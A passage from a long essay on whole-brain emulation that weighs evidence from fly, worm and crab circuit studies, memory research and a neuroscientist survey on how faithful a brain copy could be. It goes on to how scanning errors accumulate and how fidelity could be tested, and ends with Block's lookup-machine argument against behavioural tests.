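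His standard is also quite low. He wants emulations that can do human jobs, and says the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough. That may well satisfy criterion 6a, but people who hope to survive as emulations may want more, especially since some drugs alter what people choose, as a later section describes.

### Evolved systems without clean layers

The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, that we have no reason to expect information processing to be insulated from physical details in something that evolved. He compares the brain with a phone's processor. Every such chip is different at the atomic level, but engineers can predict its output exactly because they built it from elements with clear thresholds and strongly non-linear behaviour, which keep small physical differences from affecting the logic. Jones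 sees no such "digital abstraction layer" in a brain, because learning physically rebuilds synapses, so the information being processed keeps changing the hardware.

On one view, the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Proteins change shape in response to their surroundings, and one protein's output can be another's input, so a network of them can act as a circuit of logic gates. Single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, use such networks to steer towards food. Neurons inherited the same machinery and added electrical signalling. If so, an emulation that models synapses but not the molecules inside neurons would omit much of the computation.

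In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson objects that bones, lungs and muscles are also made of molecules, yet we can model and even replace them without tracking each molecule. He notes that organs are evidence that evolution produces separate modules. He adds that engineers already have reprogrammable chips, which are hardware that changes with the information it processes.

Jones's own criterion partly supports Hanson's view. A neuron fires a spike only if it reaches a clear threshold, so many small variations in the membrane disappear by the time the signal reaches the end of the axon. But spiking does little to remove the effects of slow processes. If proteins inside the cell shift its threshold over a week, the cell will behave differently even if every spike is free of noise.

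A commenter on Overcoming Bias noticed that reprogrammable chips are an awkward example for Hanson. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes using artificial evolution to configure one. He started with fifty random configurations of a hundred cells in a corner of the chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with no clock or external components, using cells that react in nanoseconds. A computer loaded each configuration onto the real chip, scored it, and bred the next generation from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

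Thompson then held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance. Several of the cells he could not hold constant had no wired path to the output. They must have affected their neighbours through some physical side effect, so a model of only the chip's wiring and logic would have left out something the circuit needed.

This shows that selection for a signal-processing task can produce a poorly insulated circuit. But Thompson scored every configuration on the same piece of silicon, so there was no selection against depending on that chip's quirks. Brains have to work through fevers, growth, ageing and minor injuries, and despite genetic differences between individuals. So we should expect them to be insulated from whatever commonly varied while they evolved, but we have much less reason to expect insulation from whatever stayed constant. Another commenter on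 Overcoming Bias adds that brains have functions besides signal processing, and that evolution can't reach every design from where it starts. Brains are therefore probably insulated from some biological details but not others, and only measurement can show which.

### How far a wiring diagram goes

The best evidence that a model can leave out most biological detail comes from flies. Shiu, Sterne, Spiller and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, describe the Berkeley fly model mentioned earlier. It has some 50 million synaptic connections and uses one of the simplest kinds of model neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron's voltage *v* obeys an equation of this form:

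τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + s

Incoming signals *s* push a neuron's voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting value *v₀* over a time *τ*. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The model has no ion channels, no branching cells and no learning.

Besides the sugar experiment, the researchers activated the model's water-sensing neurons and correctly predicted which cells respond to the taste of water and are needed to start feeding. The model also predicted how tastes interact when a fly senses them together. When the researchers activated touch-sensitive neurons, activity spread to a small set of cells that matched the known circuit for cleaning the antennae. These predictions come from the wiring and the chemical used at each synapse, so the details the model omits can't matter much for these responses.

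However, they are fast reactions along fairly direct routes from sense organs to muscles, and most flies share them. The experiments didn't test anything that only some flies had learnt.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, then used machine learning to adjust the cells' unknown properties until the network could detect motion in video. Cells of the same type shared properties, so a network of about 45,000 neurons had only 734 adjustable numbers. The researchers did not train it on recordings of neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring and the task were enough to recover much of what individual cell types do.

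This result depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Motion detection is easy to specify as a task, and the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times across the eye. Nobody could specify a comparable task for the parts of Anna's brain that hold her memories of school. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work when connections are sparse.

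In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested whether knowing a network's wiring is enough to predict its activity. They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron properties. They then trained the student and checked whether its activity matched the teacher's. Often it did not, because many settings of the unknown properties were compatible with the same wiring. Such a student can simulate the teacher without emulating it. But when they also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the other neurons usually matched too.

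That result is encouraging for Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to combine wiring with recordings, since a modest sample might be enough. But it comes from artificial networks, and the student already had the right kind of equations and lacked only the right numbers. A brain may contain influences that the equations don't include.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and recorded the responses of the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals did not travel as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift to cells with the right receptors, whether or not a synapse connects them. Some of the responses disappeared in mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally.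 Some of the drifting signals acted in less than a second, too fast to treat them as a slow background influence.

A map of measured signals between neurons in the worm C. elegans predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than its anatomy did. The worm's connectome therefore omits a route by which neurons communicate, in which some cells release peptides and others detect them. To include this route, an emulation might not need to model individual molecules. A record of which cells release each peptide and which have receptors for it might be enough, and would add a second connectome to the anatomical one. But like ion channels, peptides and their receptors mostly don't show up under an electron microscope.

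### Different settings, same behaviour

The properties that a connectome does not specify might not matter if many different values work equally well. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), using a three-neuron model of the circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million combinations of different versions of each neuron and different synaptic strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a rhythm like the animals'. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable activity even though the strengths of their synapses and ion channels were very different.

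Real animals of the same species probably differ a good deal in these properties and still function well, so many combinations of settings would work for an emulation that only has to behave like a normal human brain. But 98% of the combinations tested failed. The settings have to suit one another, and builders can't assume that typical values for each part will produce a working system. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues had already shown this for a single model neuron in 2002. They averaged the settings of many versions that behaved alike, and the resulting neuron behaved differently from all of them.

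Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions may also behave differently under stress. For *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012), Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed the stomach circuits of crabs. Between 7 and 23 °C, roughly the range a crab might encounter in the sea, the rhythm sped up but the neurons kept firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals, then recovered when the circuits cooled.

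We should expect this from the insulation argument, once we restrict it to conditions that the species actually met. It also makes emulations harder to test. An emulation of Anna could match her brain's activity through weeks of ordinary life because a different setting produced the same result, and the difference might appear only when she had a high fever or lost someone she loved. Comparing the two under disturbance is therefore far more informative than recording more ordinary days, but many of these disturbances are ones that nobody would inflict on a person to improve a model.

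### Replacing a neuron's insides

Some neuroscientists doubt that a point neuron can reproduce what a real neuron does, because real neurons are so complex. A real neuron's inputs arrive along branching fibres called dendrites, where nearby signals can amplify one another before they reach the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity. They fed many patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond.

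A network needed between five and eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the extra complexity came from a single known molecular mechanism. The deep network also predicted responses to inputs quite unlike its training data.

The study is evidence both for and against modelling neurons in more detail. A neuron of this type does much more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so a point-neuron model would get many of its spikes wrong. But a program that doesn't model dendrites or ion channels could still reproduce its firing, as we would expect if scale separation holds at the level of the neuron.

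This result falls short of providing a component for an emulation. The researchers copied a computer model, so they could generate as much training data as they liked, whereas a scanned neuron is dead and provides none. They also kept the synapses fixed. A replacement that predicts a neuron's current spikes perfectly might be unable to represent how the neuron changes during learning, which depends on molecules that the network left out.

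Neurons can sometimes keep a function after losing much of their structure. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded most strongly to lines at about the same angle. This suggests that a cell's preferred angle doesn't depend on any one branch, but something a person learnt in a single afternoon might.

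### Memory and ongoing activity

Jones points out that a map of a dead brain doesn't record its electrical state at the moment of death. If memories depended on that state, an emulation built from the map would start without them.

Surgery provides good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous neural firing. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow to operate on the heart or major arteries. The brain's electrical activity can cease altogether, yet *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) argues from the clinical literature that patients still have their long-term memories when they wake up. The brain must therefore also be able to restart itself from a silent state.

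Builders probably don't need to capture every neuron's voltage at the moment of scanning. They might start an emulation in a generic state and let it settle, much as a patient wakes from anaesthesia. The emulation would lose whatever the person was thinking just before the scan, but surgical patients lose that too, and we still consider them the same people.

The evidence doesn't show that wiring alone is enough. The patients' proteins, receptors and chemical modifications were all still in place when blood flow returned, so any of them could have held the memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that drugs that block protein synthesis can disrupt a memory if given around the time of learning, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later. Memories therefore don't need constant protein synthesis to last, but they may still depend on the proteins already there.

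Cooling even raises doubt about whether the exact synapses matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a study in which chilling made the spines on hippocampal neurons vanish, and say that the spines reappeared in the same places on warming. But the study's title states that spines "proliferate excessively" on rewarming, which doesn't sound like a return to the original arrangement. If something similar happens in patients who are cooled, then either the exact set of spines matters less than people assume, or something else guides them back into place.

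Most neuroscientists still think that memory lies mainly in the synapses. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the great majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. In a 2025 *Science* study, which Carboncopies (2025), a foundation that promotes brain emulation, chose for its journal club, researchers reconstructed neurons that had been active while mice formed a memory. These neurons had gained connections through axon swellings that each contact several partners at once, and some of their synapses had grown, but they had no strong preference for connecting with one another. Their mitochondria and their contacts with astrocytes, a type of glial cell, had also changed. An electron microscope scan could record all of these features, but it wouldn't show which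 of them the memory needs.

Memories may not stay in the same cells. *What makes memories last*, an article in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, contrasts stable synapses with "representational drift", in which different neurons can come to represent the same thing over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour hardly changes. If drift is common, scans of Anna on Monday and Friday would produce different emulations, and both would be correct. The two emulations would share a relation among many cells. Nobody knows how to describe that relation, so copying each cell accurately might be the only way to preserve it.

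### The body, hormones and glia

Some thinkers give the body a more central role than Sandberg and Bostrom do. In a passage quoted by TechCentral, the philosopher Andy Clark calls the mind "first and foremost, an organ for controlling the biological body". An emulation without a body would receive none of the signals that the original brain had learned to use over a lifetime.

That is a strong reason to give the emulation a body, but only a weak one to simulate that body in detail. People who lose all movement and feeling below the neck keep their memories and remain recognisably themselves. A simulated body could supply the signals that matter to the brain, such as plausible heartbeats, hunger and touch, without a cell-by-cell model of the liver. These patients still have a working head, some nerves from their internal organs and hormones in their blood, so they aren't evidence that a brain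 could do without a body altogether.

Hormones are probably among the easier details to include. They reach the brain mostly through the blood, so a single number that changes over time might describe each hormone's supply to the whole brain. Working out how each type of cell responds is much harder, and a mistake there could affect the entire brain. For instance, too little thyroid hormone can leave a person slow and depressed even if every synapse is intact.

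It is harder to decide how much detail an emulation needs about glia, which are roughly as numerous as neurons. Astrocytes, one type of glia, clear away neurotransmitters and regulate the ions around synapses. If they do this the same way everywhere, an emulation could replace them with a general rule. If a particular memory depends partly on where a particular astrocyte touches a synapse, which the mouse results don't rule out, the emulation has to include those contacts. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the importance of glia, neuromodulators, particular proteins and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) is still poorly understood.

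Planned work on small animals could help to settle which biological details an emulation needs. If researchers collect every kind of data from the same animals, modellers can remove one kind at a time and see whether the predictions get worse. The answers may not apply to people, though.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists from August to October 2024. They invited 305 people who had published on the physical basis of memory, most of them found by searching the medical literature, and 4,125 people whose email addresses appeared in the booklets of Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the memory experts $75 and the conference group $20. Thirty-three of the experts and 279 of the conference group responded, about 12% and 7% of those with working email addresses. Of these 312 people, 230 finished the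 survey.

About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in neural connections and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. But when asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a brain, a majority thought this would include the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible, since a synapse's strength might store the memory while a scanner would have to detect its receptors to determine that strength. Someone can therefore agree that synapses store memories without agreeing that a wiring map is sufficient.

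The researchers then described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals before cooling it for storage, and asked respondents to assume that it had worked perfectly on an animal. The median probability that at least some long-term memories could in theory be read from the preserved brain was 41%. Answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median. The median was 30% among the memory experts and 50% among the conference group, but there were so few experts that the difference could be due to chance.

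The median was 40% for an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, if scientists had recordings from other members of the species but none from the animal itself. The median rose to 62% if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells. Respondents evidently thought these extra recordings would supply something that structure and species-wide knowledge might not.

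Respondents also estimated when the first emulation of each species would exist.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are medians for each column. They are much more cautious than the estimates that the Allen Institute relayed in 2026.

All three authors have ties to brain preservation. Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death, and Andrew McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research, funded the study. These ties matter mainly because they may have influenced the choice of questions, such as asking people to assume perfect preservation. The results do little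 to promote brain preservation, and the authors have made the responses public.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. The paper answers that the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, and that about three quarters of those who started the survey finished it. The invitation's wording helps, but the completion rate is no evidence about the more than 90% who never replied.

McKenzie and colleagues later put the statement about synapses to people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. Of the 21 who gave one of the standard answers, 17 (81%) agreed. The gap between them and the neuroscientists is smaller than one might expect, since the biostasis workers have a much greater stake in the answer.

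## Simplified and lossy emulations

Every emulation will be simpler than the brain it copies, but only some simplifications lose anything that matters. An emulation is lossy if it discards or guesses information that made a functional difference in the original brain. Retyping a handwritten recipe discards the handwriting, but the cake comes out the same. Rounding every quantity to the nearest hundred grams changes the cake, because the flour stays about right but the salt is rounded down to zero.

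A simplification that is harmless for one purpose can be lossy for another. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, searched simulations of the fly's nervous system for small sets of neurons that could do a particular job. One test case was a walking circuit that other researchers had already pruned to 148 neurons. It worked in all 32 trials with fresh settings, but failed if it lost any one of its three interneurons, the cells between its inputs and its motor neurons. The pruned circuit keeps its rhythm but reportedly no longer changes speed with the strength of the stimulus, a loss that a test of rhythm alone would miss. When Mahdavi and colleagues varied only the task, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons, with only 3 of 11 optional neurons in common. A living fly may need neurons that these simulations can do without.

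### What each kind of loss would do

Builders could lose information in at least five ways. The table gives the most likely effects on Anna, though most entries are extrapolations from single cells, animals or patients.

| Loss | Memory | Skill | Temperament | Later development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser parts | Similar memories blur | Precise timing suffers | Perhaps little change | Limited if the parts cannot change as neurons do | Good for single cells, none for people |
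| Averaged cell properties | Mostly kept, some hard to recall | Uneven | Closer to the average person | Reacts to events more as an average person would | Good for small circuits, indirect for people |
| Missing tissue | Gaps that depend on the place | Loses what the tissue did | Depends on the place | Some recovery if learning works | Good for large injuries, poor for scattered loss |
| No neuromodulation | Stored but poorly used | Slow and hard to start | Severely changed | Learns little from reward | Good that it matters, poor on how much detail it needs |
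| Frozen learning | No lasting new memories | No new skills | Unchanged at first | Almost none | Very good |

We know most about the effects of using coarser parts, because researchers can compare a simplified model neuron with the detailed one it came from. Modellers can often merge many of the detailed neuron's compartments while keeping its responses. Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there is no accepted rule for when to stop merging. Longer time steps can also make model neurons fire together when the real ones would not.

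Builders who fill in unreadable settings with averages risk the averaging failure described earlier. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that the averaged neuron in that study fired three spikes per burst, while each of the 164 neurons used to compute the average fired one. Marder adds that in real crabs, a given property of a particular neuron varies two- to sixfold between animals.

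Measuring the individual does not guarantee success either. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* describes models of the neurons that drive a leech's heart. The researchers had measured synaptic strengths in the same animals whose activity they wanted to reproduce, but the models' output did not match that activity. One explanation they suggest is that the circuit depends on the relative strengths of its inputs, so a small error in one can upset the balance among them.

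If Anna's memories are stored in the pattern of her synapses and the scan captures that pattern, an emulation that uses average cell properties might still preserve most of her memories. Her temperament is more at risk from averaging. Linssen and Koene give the example of an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. Its common variants are associated with differences in working memory. An emulation that used the species average would lose that difference, along with many others too small to notice individually. Builders could recover some of them from Anna's genome, but not those that arose during her life.

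Even a good scan will lose some tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a method that cuts the brain into columns and damages strips up to 5 micrometres wide between them. Few cells would fit inside such a strip, but software has to match every axon that crosses it with its continuation on the other side, and a wrong match joins two cells that were not connected in the original brain. For larger gaps, they suggest filling in generic neurons with typical connections. This might keep the surrounding circuits stable, but the patch would contain nothing Anna had learnt.

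They also consider using a generic spinal cord, although a real cord does some learning. With a generic cord, the emulation might spend months effectively paralysed while it relearned to control its body. They don't think this would threaten its identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people. But there is little reason to accept the loss, because the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons and would add almost nothing to the work of scanning.

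A reconstruction can also miss single synapses. Linssen and Koene note that manual checks of a map of a fly larva's brain suggested it had missed some connections. They warn that such omissions in a reconstruction of a human brain could erase or distort memories, as amnesia does. Nobody knows what share of her synapses Anna could safely lose. McKenzie and colleagues treat the loss as a matter of degree, since some memories might disappear while others remain.

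Omitting neuromodulation is more likely to change a person's character than any other omission. Sandberg and Bostrom think that modelling all of it is "probably crucial", because it affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Zanichelli and colleagues found that models still mostly leave it out. Parkinson's disease gives some idea of the effects of a partial loss. Patients lose many of the cells that supply dopamine, so they move slowly and often become apathetic or depressed, though early in the disease most still remember their lives well. The standard drug, levodopa, can restore much of a patient's movement even though it raises the supply of dopamine without targeting particular synapses, so a crude model of dopamine may be far better than none.

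An emulation with frozen synapses could remember Anna's wedding and speak her languages, but it would forget each conversation soon after it ended. This is the most certain effect in the table, because the brain can't store a lasting memory without changing something. It is much less clear which slow changes an emulation would need to develop as Anna would have. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days. But over months, dendrites grow and retract branches, which probably matters for learning. A model that could strengthen existing synapses but never form new ones might learn well at first and worse later.

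### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, each of strength *w*, and a scan measures each one with an independent error of 10%. Like the random disturbances described earlier, these errors partly cancel, so their typical total is only:

0.1w × √10,000 = 10w

The true total is 10,000*w*, so the neuron's summed input is off by about 0.1%. A second scanner might have no random error but a calibration fault that overstates the strength of every synapse by 2%. These errors don't cancel, so the total is also off by 2%. The second scanner is about five times more accurate for each synapse but twenty times less accurate for the neuron's summed input.

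Most real errors will be partly shared. If each synapse has an error of typical size *s*, and the errors of any two synapses have a correlation of *ρ*, the relative error in the sum of *N* inputs is

s × √((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

If the error per synapse (*s*) is 10% and a neuron has 10,000 synapses (*N*), a correlation of 0.01 between the synapses' errors raises the error in the neuron's total input from 0.1% to 1%. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by comparing synapses in pairs. So we can't tell from a scanner's average accuracy per synapse how well the emulation's neurons will work.

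Missed synapses cause both kinds of error. If the scan misses a random tenth of each neuron's inputs, the total falls by 10%. This is a shared error, and builders who know the miss rate can correct it by scaling up the remaining inputs. The number of inputs lost still varies by chance from neuron to neuron, typically by about 30 out of the 9,000 that are left, or 0.3%. Scaling doesn't restore the particular connections that were lost, so it would do little for a memory that depended on them.

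The arithmetic assumes that all the inputs are equally strong, are active at the same time, push in the same direction and simply add up. Real neurons violate each of these assumptions. If only 100 inputs are active at once, the independent errors leave the total off by 1% instead of 0.1%. A few very strong synapses, or a cluster that the dendrite amplifies, would also leave fewer inputs over which errors can cancel.

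Inhibition makes the largest difference. Suppose 5,050 inputs excite the neuron and 4,950 inhibit it, leaving a net excitation of 100*w*. The independent errors still total about 10*w*, but that is now 10% of the net. A 2% error shared by all the synapses changes the net by only 2%, but if only the excitatory synapses are 2% too strong, they add 101*w*, which roughly doubles the net. Excitation and inhibition often nearly balance in the cortex, so builders have to know which synapses share an error as well as how large it is.

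Rounding each synapse's strength to save memory is fairly safe because the resulting errors are nearly independent. By contrast, averaged cell properties, a wrong rule for inferring a synapse's strength from its size, and a missing neuromodulator each affect many cells in the same way. Wrong guesses usually cause shared errors because builders apply the same guess everywhere.

### The standard of ordinary change

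The noise standard described earlier suits activity from moment to moment. For lasting differences, we can extend the earlier idea of comparing Anna with herself on different days, and allow the emulation to differ from her as much as she would from herself after a night, a year or a mild illness. If *A₀* is Anna at the time of the scan and *Aₜ* is Anna after time *t*, this standard of ordinary change requires

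d(E, A₀) ≤ d(Aₜ, A₀)

Allowing an emulation to differ from the original only as much as a person changes overnight is a strict standard, while allowing a year's worth of change is a generous one. We accept how flu changes us mainly because the changes are temporary, so a mild illness is a poor benchmark for permanent errors.

Anna's brain would change physically during that year. In the mouse studies that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, some synaptic spines changed within hours or days, while most remained stable for months. Neurons also die, "by the thousands every day" according to an essay in The New Atlantis. That figure is loose, but even at 10,000 a day Anna would lose only about 3.7 million in a year, or 0.004% of her 86 billion. The essay warns that our failure to notice a few deaths doesn't show that we could survive losing every neuron at once. Anna wouldn't notice losing 3.7 million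 neurons one by one from all over her brain, but losing them from a single spot would be a small stroke. At the density of the human sample mapped so far, about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, they would fill a cube 6 millimetres across.

One worry is that small losses add up. Ten simplifications that each change Anna as much as one night would together change her by about three nights' worth if they were unrelated, and by ten if they all pushed the same way. The allowance therefore has to cover the total. Losses can also interact. Mahdavi and colleagues measure this by comparing the damage *D* from removing two neurons together with the damage from removing each alone:

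γ = D(both) − D(first) − D(second)

If two neurons back each other up, either can be removed without harm, but not both, and *γ* is positive. In small artificial networks, such interactions explained why ranking neurons one at a time failed to identify the ones that mattered. In the walking circuit, the main interaction was negative because the first removal had already broken the circuit. But backup is common in biology, so builders should test their simplifications together.

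Some losses grow only after the emulation starts. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* (Alonso, Rue and Marder, 2023) describes a model neuron that adjusts its own ion channels to keep its activity near a target. In one run, its activity appeared to be on target by minute 5, but the channels kept drifting. The pattern had changed by minutes 20 and 30, and by minute 50 the cell was firing continuously, which a test at minute 5 would not have revealed.

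A second objection is that the brain regulates its own changes, whereas scanning errors can occur anywhere. Marder reports that the stomach circuits of crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had stopped working by 31 °C, while those of crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a strong rhythm. At 11 °C they all looked normal. The crabs' nervous systems had adapted to the warmer water while preserving their function. A random change of the same size would probably do neither, since random searches of model neurons' settings rarely find combinations that tolerate heat. The same is probably true of synapses, because ordinary turnover mostly affects a changeable minority of spines, while a scanner can also miss connections that have lasted for decades.

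The standard therefore works better if *d* measures what the brain does, including under stress, than if it counts altered parts. An emulation that copied the brain's self-regulation might repair some scanning errors by itself. But self-regulation would adjust its activity towards built-in targets, and if the builders had guessed those targets, the repairs could make the emulation less like Anna.

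Averaged parameters raise a problem that nobody could see by testing one person. Suppose a method of emulation moves everyone's shyness a fifth of the way towards the population average, and suppose that people's shyness ordinarily changes by 0.3 standard deviations in a year. Someone one standard deviation shyer than average moves by 0.2 and passes. Most people pass, yet all the differences between them have shrunk by a fifth. Ordinary change doesn't do this, because as some people move towards the average, others move away from it. A very unusual person, three standard deviations out, moves by 0.6 and fails. The standard therefore catches the method's effect on unusual people but allows it to make everyone else more alike. To detect that, testers would have to check whether a group of emulations is as varied as the people they came from. (Shared errors in what a whole population values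 are the subject of a later section.)

### Linssen and Koene's functional tests

Applying any such standard requires measuring how much two versions of a person differ. Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of functional tests, whose results would settle how detailed an emulation should be. Nobody can say in advance whether adding compartments per neuron would improve an emulation more than increasing numerical precision, because such choices interact. Builders would first decide what the emulation has to reproduce. They could then compare versions that differ in these choices and look for the highest fidelity a given budget allows, meaning the closest match between the emulation's whole profile of test results and the original's.

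The first group of tests examines the network, including how often neurons fire, the gaps between their spikes, how strongly their activity is correlated or synchronised, and how the network responds to stimuli. The second group is standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding. In the Stroop test, for instance, a person sees the name of one colour printed in another and has to name the colour of the ink. Other tests are personal, such as questions about particular memories or the person's field of expertise. Linssen and Koene don't prescribe a strict order, but it makes sense to begin with the network, since builders can test part of the model before the emulation is complete enough to interview.

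The baseline is either the original person's results or those of typical, or "stereotyped", brains. The emulation should match the baseline and not beat it, so if Anna is dyslexic, her emulation should be dyslexic too. This is a good rule, but it works only when the baseline is Anna's own results. Builders who tuned the emulation to match typical brains would push it toward the average, which is the same error that averaged parameters introduce.

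Linssen and Koene also want evidence that each test gives consistent results and measures what it claims to. They accept that a comprehensive battery of tests would be necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody yet knows which tests it should contain or what scores would be adequate.

They suggest giving the first battery right after the upload, because life as an emulation could soon change someone's personality and desires for reasons unrelated to the copy's quality. But some early results would be misleading. An emulation with a generic spinal cord would fail every movement test, although it might recover within months, while one with the kind of faulty learning rule described earlier might pass everything. Testers would therefore need to repeat the battery, but the longer they waited, the harder it would be to separate faults in the copy from the effects of life as an emulation.

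### When the original is gone

The scan would probably destroy Anna's brain, so the builders would have to measure beforehand anything they want to compare with her emulation. Linssen and Koene expect destructive scans but do not discuss the lack of a baseline afterwards. The builders would also have to test Anna several times, because they can't tell from one set of results how much she varies from night to night. To allow the emulation to differ from Anna by as much as she changes in a year, they would need to start testing her at least a year before the scan.

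The builders could check the finished model against recordings of Anna's brain activity that they had kept back, though these would cover only a tiny share of her neurons. Researchers can test the method more fully on animals by training a mouse, scanning it and seeing whether the emulation has learnt the same things. Repeating this with enough mice would show how often the method works, but not whether it had worked for Anna.

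Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two checks that don't need the original person. Researchers can use software to grow an artificial network and cut it into virtual slices, then run the reconstruction program on the slices and compare the result with the original network. This catches only the kinds of error that someone thought to include in the artificial data. Researchers can also feed the same recorded sensory signals to a simplified emulation and to the most detailed one they can run, and compare the two. If they agree, the simplification probably did little harm. But both emulations come from the same scan, so they share its errors and could agree perfectly while both being wrong about Anna.

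Keeping the brain slices would allow a later team to scan them again with better equipment. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some methods produce durable slices, while software that deletes images during processing to save space would leave no images to recheck. A second scan could correct the wiring, but not the electrical properties that neither scan can detect.

The emulation's report that it feels like Anna is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it would judge this with whatever memories and temperament it had received, and people don't usually notice when a memory is completely gone. Anna's family could ask it about things she never wrote down, but their memories are unreliable too. Before the scan, Anna could record and seal several hundred memories for testers to draw questions from at random. But she would mostly choose memories that came to mind easily, and those may be the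 most likely to survive.

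## Systems that behave like a person but compute differently

Asking an emulation about Anna's sealed memories tests what it says, but a system might give her answers without working anything like her brain. A behavioural duplicate of Anna would act as she would, but through a different internal process. If such a system could exist, no behavioural test would be enough to show that the builders had emulated her.

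### The lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up everything it says. He uses it to argue against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
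2. A large enough team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's side makes sense. To keep that party consistent, they might write the replies that a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
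4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

Most people accept step 4 at once, but it needs some support. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters simultaneously by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant. A designed machine that could learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, so the objection is not that people designed this one. The argument excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, so Martians with a very different psychology from ours could still be intelligent.

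The list would be too long to store. A conversation of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, possible word sequences. Most of them are gibberish, but the number is still enormous if we count only meaningful sentences. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and estimates 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. Even at one reply per cubic Planck length, the universe could not hold a reply to every possible opening remark.

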